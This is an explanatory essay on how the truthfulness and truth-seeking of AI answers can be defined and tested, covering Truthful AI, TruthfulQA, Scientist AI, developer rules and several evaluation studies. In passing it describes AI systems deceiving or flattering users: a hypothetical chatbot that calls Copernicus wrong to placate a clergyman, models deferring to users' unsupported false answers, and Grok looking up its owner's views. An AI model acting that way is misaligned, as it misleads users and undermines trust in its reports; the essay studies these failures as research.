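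The claim that COVID-19 had a natural origin may be true even if it was premature. Studies in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave, on average, a 77% probability to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident. An advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded in 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but the group could not exclude a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied the information it had requested.

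The public could have heard from the start that the origin of the virus was still undetermined. On 6 February 2020 the US National Academies of Sciences replied to the White House that the closest known relative of the virus came from bats, and that scientists needed more genetic data to determine its origin. The *Lancet* letter cited that cautious reply as further support for its own conclusion.

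## The standard of truth for AI answers

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict how documents continue, using documents written by people from communities that contradict one another. Text about the origin of COVID-19, for example, includes the *Lancet* letter, the cautious reply that it cited, and many posts by people who were sure of a laboratory leak.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both, even where they conflict. Suppose each article has a single author, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. If an article opens with a statement from A, its author is twice as likely to believe only A as to believe both sets. The next statement then comes from A with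 probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. A model can learn a lot about the authors and predict this perfectly without learning whether A or B is right, and it would continue an article that opened with B just as readily.

A model might still learn something about truth. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful writers resemble one another in belief and style, so a model can learn to treat them as a group. The hypothesis doesn't settle whether such a model has learned to recognise truth or only the surface features of truthful writing. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) studied how models represent true and false statements internally, using simple examples such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." All the statements were uncontroversial, and the study did not try to separate what is true from what educated people believe, though the two can differ,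 as they did in 1543, when most educated people thought the Earth did not move.

### Three answers about Copernicus

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, imagines a chatbot in that year. It has learned from vast amounts of church text, and a user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. The post gives three possible responses:

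- **Dishonest:** The chatbot thinks Copernicus is probably right. But the user is a clergyman who might get angry, so it answers that the theory is false.
- **Honest but not truth-seeking:** The chatbot believes the theory is false because it contradicts the Pope, and says so.
- **Honest and truth-seeking:** The chatbot reasons that astronomical observations are a more reliable source than the Pope. It answers that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

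The first two responses give the user exactly the same answer, so nobody could tell them apart without knowing what the chatbot believed.

An *honest AI* says what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. A *truthful AI* avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define these properties, and a third that connects them, as rules about every statement S:

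- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. The chatbot that trusts the Pope is honest but deluded. A system that has no beliefs and never says anything is honest, undeluded and truthful, so developers also have to ask for useful answers.

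A *truth-seeking AI* revises what it learned in training when evidence and reasoning call for it. The term describes how a system reaches its beliefs and doesn't guarantee that they are correct. For example, in 1543 Copernicus's system predicted the positions of the planets about as well as Ptolemy's, and nobody had seen the yearly shift in the stars caused by the Earth's motion, which Bessel would measure in 1838. A chatbot that weighed this evidence at the time might have concluded that the Earth probably stands still. It would have been wrong, but it could still have been truth-seeking if it was willing to reconsider when Galileo reported the phases of Venus.

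The definition doesn't specify when a system should question what it has learned. A system can't always do so, and a rule to do so only when it would bring the system closer to the truth would require a way to recognise the truth. The post therefore lists seven failings that a truth-seeking system should avoid, such as repeating common wisdom, and suggests ways to measure them.

### Two proposals from 2021

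In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a myth or misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counted as true only if it was literally true of the real world, so a claim that holds only within a belief system or tradition counted as false. Declining to answer counted as truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they were better at imitating human misconceptions.

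Under TruthfulQA's criterion, a claim can't be true only for people who believe in astrology, but anyone who marks the answers must already know what is literally true. That is easy for a question like whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. But if learned Europeans had written a similar test in 1543, they would probably have marked Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun as false.

*Truthful AI*, by Evans and others, proposes that some institutions certify AI systems before release and that others judge complaints about particular statements afterwards. It argues for a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because it is unclear how to establish what an AI system believes. A developer could also pass an honesty test by training a system to believe a convenient falsehood.

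Since nobody knows every truth, Evans and colleagues would forbid only *negligent falsehoods*, statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Only overconfident answers would break the rule on questions the evaluators cannot settle, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees, so the rule would also have allowed a chatbot in 1543 to suggest that the Earth moves.

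Developers have since written their own rules, and some are less literal than TruthfulQA. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, and it uses this document at several stages of training. The constitution lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. Anthropic reasons that the context makes the framework clear, and that the user can still ask whether the cards predict anything. By TruthfulQA's criterion, a bare statement that a card predicts a new job would be false. The newer rule is more practical, and it doesn't make tarot true for believers, because the answer to whether tarot works is the same whoever asks.

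### Separating "someone wrote that p" from "p"

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to change how AI systems learn from text in the first place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes his proposal, *Scientist AI*, as a system that models the world and not merely human language. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version. It works roughly as follows:

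1. A program rewrites the training data. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements remain statements of fact. Almost everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time.
2. Whenever someone has asserted a claim *p*, the system must consider "*p* is true" as one possible explanation of why they did so, alongside others such as error or deceit.
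3. The system estimates the probability of *p* from all the records together, starting from a prior that favours simpler theories.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that "the Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, even though it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a model that learned directly from the text would start to repeat them. Scientist AI should instead learn more about the people who make such claims.

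Suppose 95% of the texts on the subject in 1543 stated that the Sun circles the Earth. A model that imitated them would give the same answer 95% of the time. But if their authors would have written this whether or not it was true, the texts have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they aren't evidence for either view. A Scientist AI that recognised this and started at even odds would stay at even odds, however many such texts it received. An observation four times as probable on a moving Earth as on a stationary one would then raise its probability that the Earth moves to 80%.

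The design addresses both of the chatbot's bad responses about Copernicus. Recording who said what should stop the system from treating the Pope's opinion as a fact. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, a property Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*, so the system should have no incentive to placate the clergyman.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio puts claims in scientific papers in the same category as tweets, that of things somebody said. Scientist AI can consider a scientific theory as a hypothesis without having to accept the current consensus.

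Sorting the data is hard, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting program must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. One of their examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. Nobody measures that directly, and a careful scholar in 1500 might have listed as verified that the Sun orbits the Earth. A sorting error would be serious because the system would treat the false claim as data rather than as somebody's opinion.

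There may also be too few facts to work with. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the verified statements as a small number of mathematical proofs and scientific measurements. On many subjects, the same texts could exist because *p* is true and the writers are reliable, or because *p* is false and they share a mistake. As with Nora and Omar, more texts of the same kind might never show which explanation is right. Bengio and colleagues assume that true claims will usually prevail because one fact can explain many texts at once, but so can a single authority whom everyone copies.

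The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach will be as technically solid in practice as on paper, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the system is under way and that they are testing each component at increasing scales.

### Rules for current systems

In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless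 the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Companies can comply with the second by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. A company that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

Anthropic asks Claude to be as confident as the evidence and arguments warrant, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude to be "truthful", defined in Anthropic's constitution for Claude as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes. Evans and colleagues call this honesty. On political questions, Claude should stay factually accurate and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. By default, it should not offer its own opinion on subjects such as abortion.

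The Model Spec has a similar aim. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI listed "Seek the truth together" among its principles when announcing an updated version. The rules listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Both are defaults that users can change.

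Elon Musk's company xAI has published standing instructions for its model Grok. In the May 2025 instructions, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

So neither Anthropic nor xAI treats official scientific opinion as the final word, and the US order refers to scientific inquiry rather than consensus. But these texts do not specify how strong the reasons must be for a model to contradict experts.

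### The argument for science as the standard

The case for judging AI answers by scientific practice can be set out in five steps:

1. A system that serves people from opposed communities needs some way to decide which contested factual claims to state as true.
2. If it adopts one community's view, or goes by how often a claim appears in text, its answers will depend on who has the most influence or writes the most.
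3. A better standard would make its answers depend on the facts, for reasons that people in each community can check by standards they already accept.
4. On empirical questions, public testing and open criticism meet these two conditions better than any other method people have tried.
5. So on empirical questions, the system should answer as well-tested evidence indicates, with as much confidence as that evidence supports.

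Someone who rejects the first step could have the system list what each community believes, which would work for a student of religion. But a parent who asks whether a vaccine causes autism has to make a decision, and a neutral list would make the evidence look evenly balanced. Anthropic considers it a form of dishonesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

The fourth step is a comparison, so it still holds despite the finding that about half of published results in the social and behavioural sciences fail to replicate. Researchers discovered those failures by repeating the studies, whereas users of the poison oracle had no comparable way to find its mistakes. The failures affect the last step, because a system that states a single study's result as fact will often be wrong.

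### Copying conclusions or following the procedure

One objection is that a model tied to current scientific opinion would repeat that opinion's errors. Students using it in 1950 would have read that people have 48 chromosomes, and in early 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne.

An AI system can use science as its standard by copying scientists' conclusions or by following their procedure, which means asking what people have observed, whether independent methods agree, who has tried to refute the claim, and what result would count against it. In 1950, a system that followed the procedure could have noticed how few counts supported the figure of 48 human chromosomes. It could then have been less confident in that figure, even though it could not have worked out from the papers that the answer was 46.

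A system that questions experts will also raise mistaken objections. Suppose it objects to 80% of the accepted claims that are false and to 5% of those that are true. If 1% of the claims in some well-tested area are false, the probability that a claim is false, given that the system objects, is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

The experts would be right about six times out of seven, so the system should report the accepted view and mention its own objection. If the claims come from single studies and half of them are false, the same calculation gives a 94% chance that the finding is false, and the system should say that it is probably wrong. How far the system should defer therefore depends on how reliable claims of that kind have been. That reliability depends partly on whether the agreement rests on varied evidence and a diverse community.

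*AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) suggests what the procedure could require of an AI system used in research. The system should show how its claims follow from evidence, flag contradictions with established knowledge and produce results that people can check. It should also state its uncertainty accurately and give explanations that scientists can question. Most of these requirements would also suit a chatbot.

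However, a single model can't carry out the whole procedure. Thais and colleagues argue that science is reliable because of social processes such as criticism and replication. They point out that an AI system risks nothing by fabricating data, whereas a scientist risks a career. A model that reviews its own reasoning may miss the same errors again, and a thousand copies of it add little independent evidence. People and other systems therefore need to be able to see its reasons and object to them.

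### Questions of value

An AI system can't learn what is good from scientific practice. This limits the argument above but doesn't refute it, because the argument covers only empirical questions. But many questions people ask are partly empirical and partly about what is good.

By Rudner's argument, whether the evidence is strong enough to call a pesticide harmful depends on how someone weighs a missed danger against a false alarm. Thais and colleagues think that scientists and the public should settle such trade-offs through debate, and that prediction machines are poorly suited to this. An AI system can at least report the probability of harm and explain how its answer depends on that weighting, instead of choosing a threshold without telling the user.

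Scientist AI deals with moral claims by recording who made them. People with opposed theories of ethics can all agree that a particular person said "torture is wrong". This keeps the data accurate but leaves the moral question open, and Bengio and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth. Anthropic wants Claude to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as empirical ones. This is reasonable, but no observation can settle a moral dispute the way Bessel's measurement settled the dispute over whether the Earth moves.

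Values also affect which facts a system mentions. If someone asks whether nuclear power is safe, the system could begin with Chernobyl or with nuclear power's death rate per unit of electricity, which is far lower than coal's. Both answers could be accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that its approach isn't fully neutral between ethical positions.

### Who applies the standard

Whoever decides what counts as scientific would gain influence over what millions of people hear from AI. Evans and colleagues feared that political interests could take control of the bodies that judge AI statements and use them for propaganda or censorship. Even if that didn't happen, official judgments might become entrenched, making mistakes harder to correct. For example, if chatbots had existed in 1948 and the Soviet Union had required them to be scientifically accurate, they would have had to reject genetics.

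The US order shows how a government can promote and restrict inquiry in the same document. It gives a real example of inaccuracy, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. But it also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of an ideology that distorts the truth. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race is an empirical question. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names. Researchers can dispute the cause, but a company that fears losing a contract might train its model to avoid the subject.

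Owners can influence answers too, even without intending to. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had been searching for the company's or Musk's likely views, and changed the model's instructions to require independent analysis.

Anthropic worries that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The company has also published its test of political even-handedness, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than GPT-5 and about as well as Grok 4. Because the test is public, rivals can check the result or argue that the test measures the wrong thing.

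Evans and colleagues suggest similar safeguards for official evaluators, who should explain at least some decisions in detail, treat many as provisional and avoid relying heavily on precedent. Evaluators should also let AI systems state unpopular views with suitable caveats. Users could test an answer by asking whether a day of independent research would significantly change their minds.

These safeguards work better for a standard based on procedure than for a list of approved conclusions. For example, a Soviet chatbot required to show its evidence against the existence of genes would have struggled to find any. A government could still control which evidence the system receives, so it helps to have several models from developers who don't answer to the same authority. But people might then choose the model that agrees with them, much as Peirce's friend wanted him to avoid a newspaper that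 might change his mind.

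## Tests of truth-seeking in AI systems

Several competing AI models protect people only if people can tell which ones base their answers on evidence. A single answer doesn't reveal this, because a chatbot that defers to the Pope and one that avoids offending the clergy will both deny that the Earth moves. Researchers have begun to test how AI systems arrive at their answers. Most of these tests imitate one part of scientific practice, such as openness to evidence or criticism by rivals.

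### Predictable changes of mind

People who follow Bayes' rule can't predict whether their next piece of evidence will raise or lower their belief, as the doubters in the pesticide example showed. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turned this property into a test for language models. The researchers recorded the probability a model assigned to each of many claims at the start and end of its reasoning. If claims that start out likely tend to end up rated even likelier, and unlikely ones even less likely, the reasoning is partly reinforcing the model's initial estimate, which the researchers call *belief entrenchment*.

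Let *b* be the first belief and Δb the change by the end. The test fits a straight line to the results:

Δb = M × b + c + error

The slope M is the *Martingale Score*. It is zero if the first belief gives no clue to the direction of the change, positive if the model tends to move further the way it already leaned, and negative if it tends to back away. Here is an invented example with two reasoners who start from the same beliefs about four claims:

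| First belief | Entrenched reasoner ends at | Open reasoner ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The entrenched reasoner's beliefs change by −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. Each extra 0.1 of initial belief adds 0.02 to the change, so M is 0.2. The open reasoner's beliefs change by +0.15, −0.15, −0.15 and +0.15. These changes are larger, but they show no linear trend with initial belief, so M is 0.

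He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. When a model reasoned step by step on its own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall.

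A positive score doesn't always indicate bias. If a model starts too cautiously, giving a 60% probability to events that happen 80% of the time, good reasoning should push it further in the same direction. But in forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, so initial caution is unlikely to fully explain the scores there. The researchers found no such link for conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable.

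A model can also get a perfect zero by never changing its beliefs, or by raising them all by the same amount, since the score measures only the slope. The experiments covered only a model's own reasoning, not its response to new evidence. We therefore couldn't tell from a good score whether a chatbot that believed in a stationary Earth would change its answer by the right amount after reading about Bessel's measurement.

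### Seven failures and six measures

Confirmation bias is one of the seven failures of truth-seeking in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*. The other six are:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- avoiding offence at the expense of the facts
- repeating common wisdom
- reasoning towards whatever the user already thinks
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to test

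The researchers found a promising measure for every failure except vagueness. To measure hidden confusion, common wisdom and avoiding offence, they used an AI judge to score answers to difficult conceptual questions. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.6, which is about the level of agreement between two panels of reviewers who assessed the same conference papers in 2021.

In a test of deference, a user supported a false answer without giving a reason. The false answer was easier to justify than the true one, and the models became less likely to mention points against it when the user supported it. A test of consistency measured how well a second model could predict each answer from the first model's answers to other questions.

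Researchers tested for vagueness by checking whether an answer helped another model predict related facts, such as what a web search would find. The test failed because the results conflicted depending on which model made the predictions. So there is still no working measure of whether a model's statements predict anything, which is what scientists most often ask of a theory.

Some of the successful measures are also only indirect signs of truth. The researchers checked the consistency measure against LMArena, which ranks chatbots by whose answers people prefer. The two agreed well, but people can prefer an answer that is persuasive and false.

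Training a model to avoid one failure did not reliably reduce the others. When the researchers trained models on one measure and tested them on another, the training did nothing or made the model worse in about half of the tests. Only rewarding accurate forecasts improved forecasting. Across different standing instructions, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at judging papers.

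In another experiment, they rewarded models for mentioning considerations that human writers had raised. The models got better at generating relevant points but not obviously better at weighing them. Adding the forecasting reward afterwards worked poorly, even though the two kinds of training seemed to complement each other.

The researchers regard these results as preliminary. If they hold up, "truth-seeking" refers to several loosely related abilities, and a developer who reports a good score on one has shown little about the rest.

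### Two advisers who disagree

Scientists rely on rivals to find errors they overlook in their own work. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge claims better when AI systems criticise each other. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks.

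Each participant first judged a claim true or false and stated how confident they were. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question either. In the other condition, one copy argued for one side, chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. All the AI advisers had relevant sources to cite. Afterwards the participant judged the claim again. Each condition had 448 sessions, and the table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

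| Participants | Debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |

The advantage for sceptics was small enough to be due to chance. But accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups after a debate, so debate does not seem to help mainly those who already accept mainstream science. The groups differed in how they responded to the single adviser. When participants began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, those with mainstream views ended up wrong in about 60% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. Perhaps participants with mainstream views trusted the AI more. Debate seems to have protected them from being misled in this way, which happened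 less often to sceptics.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though not by much in absolute terms. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser.

Rahman and colleagues tested only AI judges on climate claims, so the results for people apply only to COVID-19. They also gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants. On the COVID-19 claims, these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

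The experiment tested listeners, not the AI systems that advised them. In every debate, the researchers told one system to argue for a falsehood. The result supports Mill's hope that bystanders learn from a debate even if the opponents don't. But both debaters were copies of the same model, so the debates left out any objection that this model would never produce.

That may limit how much a model can learn by arguing with itself. He and colleagues also had models debate copies of themselves. None of the 18 combinations of model and instructions showed statistically significant entrenchment on forecasts, but 11 did on conference papers.

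### Weighing a scientific literature

Participants in the debate experiment judged one claim at a time, using sources that the AI systems chose to cite. An AI system that uses science as its standard has to find the relevant studies itself and decide what they show together. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 718 claims from five databases that experts maintain, covering molecular biology, nuclear physics and planets around other stars. A system has to search the literature and decide whether experts accept or reject each claim, or answer that it is uncertain.

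On 406 of the biology claims, a model that read one relevant abstract chosen by experts agreed with the database only 60% of the time. With five abstracts from a simple search, agreement fell to 52%. When the model found no clear support for a claim, it tended to answer that the claim was false, even though the supporting study might not have been among the abstracts it read.

The researchers built a system called ProClaim that searches for papers, records short facts from each one, and marks whether those facts count for or against the claim. It keeps searching until a separate program rates the evidence as sufficient. ProClaim's answers matched the databases on 73% of the 718 claims, compared with 68% for Claude Code and Codex, general-purpose agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

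The notes seem to matter more than the amount of text. For a sample of 200 claims, the researchers gave one model the evidence ProClaim had found, in different forms. Agreement was 65% when the model read abstracts, 70% with full papers where available, and 77% with the labelled facts.

The scoring makes cautious systems look worse than they are because it counts "uncertain" as a failure to agree. For the claims about planets, ProClaim matched the database 66% of the time and Claude Code 55%, but Claude Code declined to decide on a third of them. On the claims that each system did decide, Claude Code was right about 82% of the time and ProClaim about 77%. A user who would act on a wrong answer might prefer Claude Code, while one who needs an answer to every question might prefer ProClaim.

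Also, a high score shows only that a system can recover what experts currently think. Many of the claims marked false, including reported planets that astronomers later ruled out, were once in the databases or journals as true. A system that doubted these claims a few years earlier would have lost marks.

### Agents that share their errors

Having several AI systems check each claim would help, but only if their errors overlap less than those of the hundred correlated experts. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) studied this with 13 AI agents that answered the same multiple-choice questions. Six of them used the same model, Llama 3.2, with different instructions or ways of working. Four used versions of a stronger model, Qwen 2.5, and the other three each used a different model.

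On a general test of academic knowledge, the Llama agents were right 43% to 49% of the time and the Qwen agents 76% to 83%. A majority vote of all 13 agents was right on 62% of 160 questions, worse than any Qwen agent. Some standard statistical methods did even worse because they treat sources that often agree with the others as reliable, and so ranked the six Llama agents highest.

Berti-Equille's method gives each family of agents about one vote in total. Suppose all six Llama agents choose answer A, while the four Qwen agents and one other agent choose B. A wins a simple vote by six to five. If each Llama vote counts as one sixth, each Qwen vote as one quarter, and the other agent's vote as one, A gets one vote and B gets two. Discounting related agents this way raised accuracy from 62% to 72%. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

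But this discount helps only when the largest family is weaker than the other agents. When Berti-Equille formed smaller groups in which the largest family was the most accurate, discounting usually made the results worse. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the original group raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 61% to 81%, while the discounted vote stayed at about 71%. Agents may agree because they share an error or because they are all right, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell which from their answers alone.

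A small amount of outside information, 20 questions with known answers, solved the problem. Picking the single most accurate agent then worked better, and that agent was right about 80% of the time. Physicists similarly test a detector with a pulse of known size before trusting it on an unknown signal. Contested claims are harder, because an agent that does well on questions with known answers could still be wrong about a disputed one.

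Using different models does not guarantee independence either. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, no method of combining the agents beat a majority vote. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out in *Introducing talkie* that nearly all modern models are related, because they learned directly or indirectly from the web. Models from rival companies may therefore share misconceptions common online.

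### A model that has never heard of relativity

Training a model only on old texts is one way to give it different sources. This could also test whether an AI system can go beyond the accepted beliefs of its time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes the idea as a successor to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can talk like a person.

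Researchers can't simply ask a current model to pretend that it is 1911. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. The model has to learn from old texts from the beginning, and several now exist:

- A student's hobby project, TimeCapsuleLLM, uses texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. Its output is often incoherent, as Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* reports.
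- Ranke-4B is a set of models whose training texts end at dates from 1913 to 1946 (*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026)).
- TypewriterLM's knowledge ends in 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, also built a test of 2,344 historical events, which checks both what the model knows and whether it knows anything it shouldn't.
- Talkie, by Levine and colleagues, learned from 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English published before 1931.

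Talkie's training texts include material on relativity, so Hassabis's test won't work on it, but it has shown a little ability to go beyond its sources. The researchers gave it example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. It solved a few problems, though digital computers did not exist when its texts were written. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, when given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

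Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. When someone asked Talkie about a second world war, it answered that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. But it also named China and Japan as a possible source of conflict. Many sensible people in 1930 would have given the same answer, so one failed forecast is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

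It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of old texts. Library records contain wrong dates, and new editions of old books have modern introductions. An earlier version of Talkie named Roosevelt as the president in 1936, and the current version contains information about the United Nations. In a test on general relativity, one misdated physics book could give the model the answer.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model would fail the test even with perfect data. He uses Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and *abduction* (inventing a hypothesis to explain something). Zahavy thinks a language model could deduce general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with those assumptions.

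The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Einstein had very few failed predictions to learn from. Newton's theory worked extremely well, apart from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that some astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by correcting its errors would have had little reason to rethink space and time. Einstein rethought them by imagining what free fall would feel like. Zahavy suggests that AI systems would need a model of the physical world, and not just of language, to do the same.

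This argument rests on one historical case, and an experiment could test it. But a training cutoff of 1911 may be too late. By then Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and had used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model that had read the German physics journals would start with the assumption Zahavy considers hardest to invent. To test whether a model could invent it independently, the training texts would have to end before 1907.

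If a model proposed a thousand theories and one was general relativity, a physicist in 1911 could not have recognised it as the right one, although people today would. So the test would have to record which theory the model rated most probable, and which observations it suggested for deciding between them.

A test that used only cases in which accepted opinion was wrong would also be unfair. In the 1840s, astronomers attributed an irregularity in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune. A model that rejected Newton's theory at every discrepancy would discover something like relativity but miss Neptune.

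### Proofs and questions that no program can check

AI systems have already overturned some accepted beliefs in mathematics and computer science. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* stated that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially more time to solve as it gets larger. Researchers had relied on this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, an AI system from OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that researchers found simpler proofs within days.

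A computer can check proofs written in Lean, which removes most of the need to trust whoever wrote them. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that in 2026 Google DeepMind combined language models with Lean to solve nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. Anyone who distrusts DeepMind can run the checker themselves, and the result doesn't depend on whether the system that wrote the proof was biased, flattering or copied from others. They still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof by hand.

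A proof cannot settle a question about nature in the same way. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page paper proposing an approach to quantum gravity, which he developed with extensive help from the model GPT-6 Astra. The approach reproduces a known formula for black hole entropy and, at low energies, Einstein's equations. Other physicists disagreed about its value, and IO+ reports that one called it a "publicity stunt".

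Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) explains why checking the mathematics would not be enough. Physicists already have several frameworks for quantum gravity but no experimental evidence that favours one of them. A new theory can be consistent and agree with every existing observation, yet still describe a different universe from ours. Einstein's general theory of relativity also had to be tested against measurements made during an eclipse.

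Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended tasks. The tests of truth-seeking suggest one reason. Developers can reward a model for a proof that passes the checker or a forecast that comes true, but training models on forecasts did little to improve their other reasoning. Belief entrenchment was also weaker in forecasting than on the Reddit opinions, where no outcome will show who was right.

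Many contested claims have a definite answer that a program cannot find by checking a text. Finding out whether a pesticide harms bees, for example, takes new experiments. A model can still forecast the results before the experiments are run. Communities that disagree could then compare its forecasts with the results, as they could with forecasts from any other source.
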